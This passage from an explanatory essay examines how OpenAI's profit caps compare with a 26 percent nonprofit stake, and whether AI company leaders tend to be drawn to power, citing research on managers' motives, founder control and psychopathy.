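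| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but much worse if AI makes OpenAI worth a large part of the world economy, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for.

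The change doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders wanted unlimited wealth, because Altman had no shares to benefit from it and OpenAI said it needed a simpler structure to raise enormous sums. Investors have good reasons to dislike a cap even if their own wants are satiable. A pension fund, for example, invests for many thousands of people and can use every extra dollar. The cap also limited what investors could earn, not anyone's power. The nonprofit's board and the company's executives decided how to use the AI.

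### Who ends up in charge

Even if most people would be content with a guaranteed share, AI company leaders may not be. Suppose one person in 20 has a strong love of control, and such people are five times as likely as others to reach the top of an AI company. They would then hold about 21 percent of the top posts. With seven leading companies, the chance that at least one has such a leader would be about 80 percent, compared with 30 percent if the posts went to people at random.

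Nobody knows the real numbers, but research on managers supports some selection of this kind. In a study published in 1976, the psychologists David McClelland and David Burnham scored the motives of more than 50 managers at a large American company from stories the managers wrote. Over 70 percent had a stronger need for power than men in general. The better managers had this need but also had strong self-control, and they used their influence more for the company than for themselves. So a need for power doesn't by itself make someone dangerous, and a company that avoided everyone who had it might end up with worse managers.

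Some founders also seem to accept a smaller fortune to stay in charge. The business scholar Noam Wasserman studied more than 6,000 American start-ups and found in 2017 that valuations were roughly a fifth lower when the founder remained chief executive, and also roughly a fifth lower when the founder kept control of the board. But investors may insist on replacing founders mainly at the most promising companies, in which case keeping control didn't cause the lower valuations. Altman said at the trial, drawing on his years of advising start-ups, that founders rarely give up power while things are going well.

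Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people who seize power are unusually likely to be psychopathic, narcissistic, sadistic or Machiavellian. He cited no study, and his claim was not about people who run companies. The link between psychopathy and ordinary leadership appears to be weak. In a 2019 analysis of 92 samples by Karen Landay and colleagues, people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely than others to become leaders.

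Fights for control also affect who leads AI companies. Leaders who remain after several such fights are likely to be good at winning them, whether or not they enjoy power. Musk left OpenAI after failing to get the terms he wanted. Most of the directors who removed Altman in 2023 lost their seats when he returned.

Selection for large moral ambitions may be at least as strong. In 2015 few people expected a nonprofit AI laboratory to make anyone rich, so it attracted people who thought AI would decide humanity's future. In a message in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, Brockman hoped to shift the discussion towards humanity winning rather than any one group or company. He and Sutskever later described their talks with Musk as possibly the highest-stakes conversation in history. People who think like this may be unusually careful with power, as those two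 eventually were, or they may decide that the stakes are too high to trust anyone else with it. A board that screened candidates only to exclude the greedy would pass both kinds, since both might live modestly and give most of their money away.
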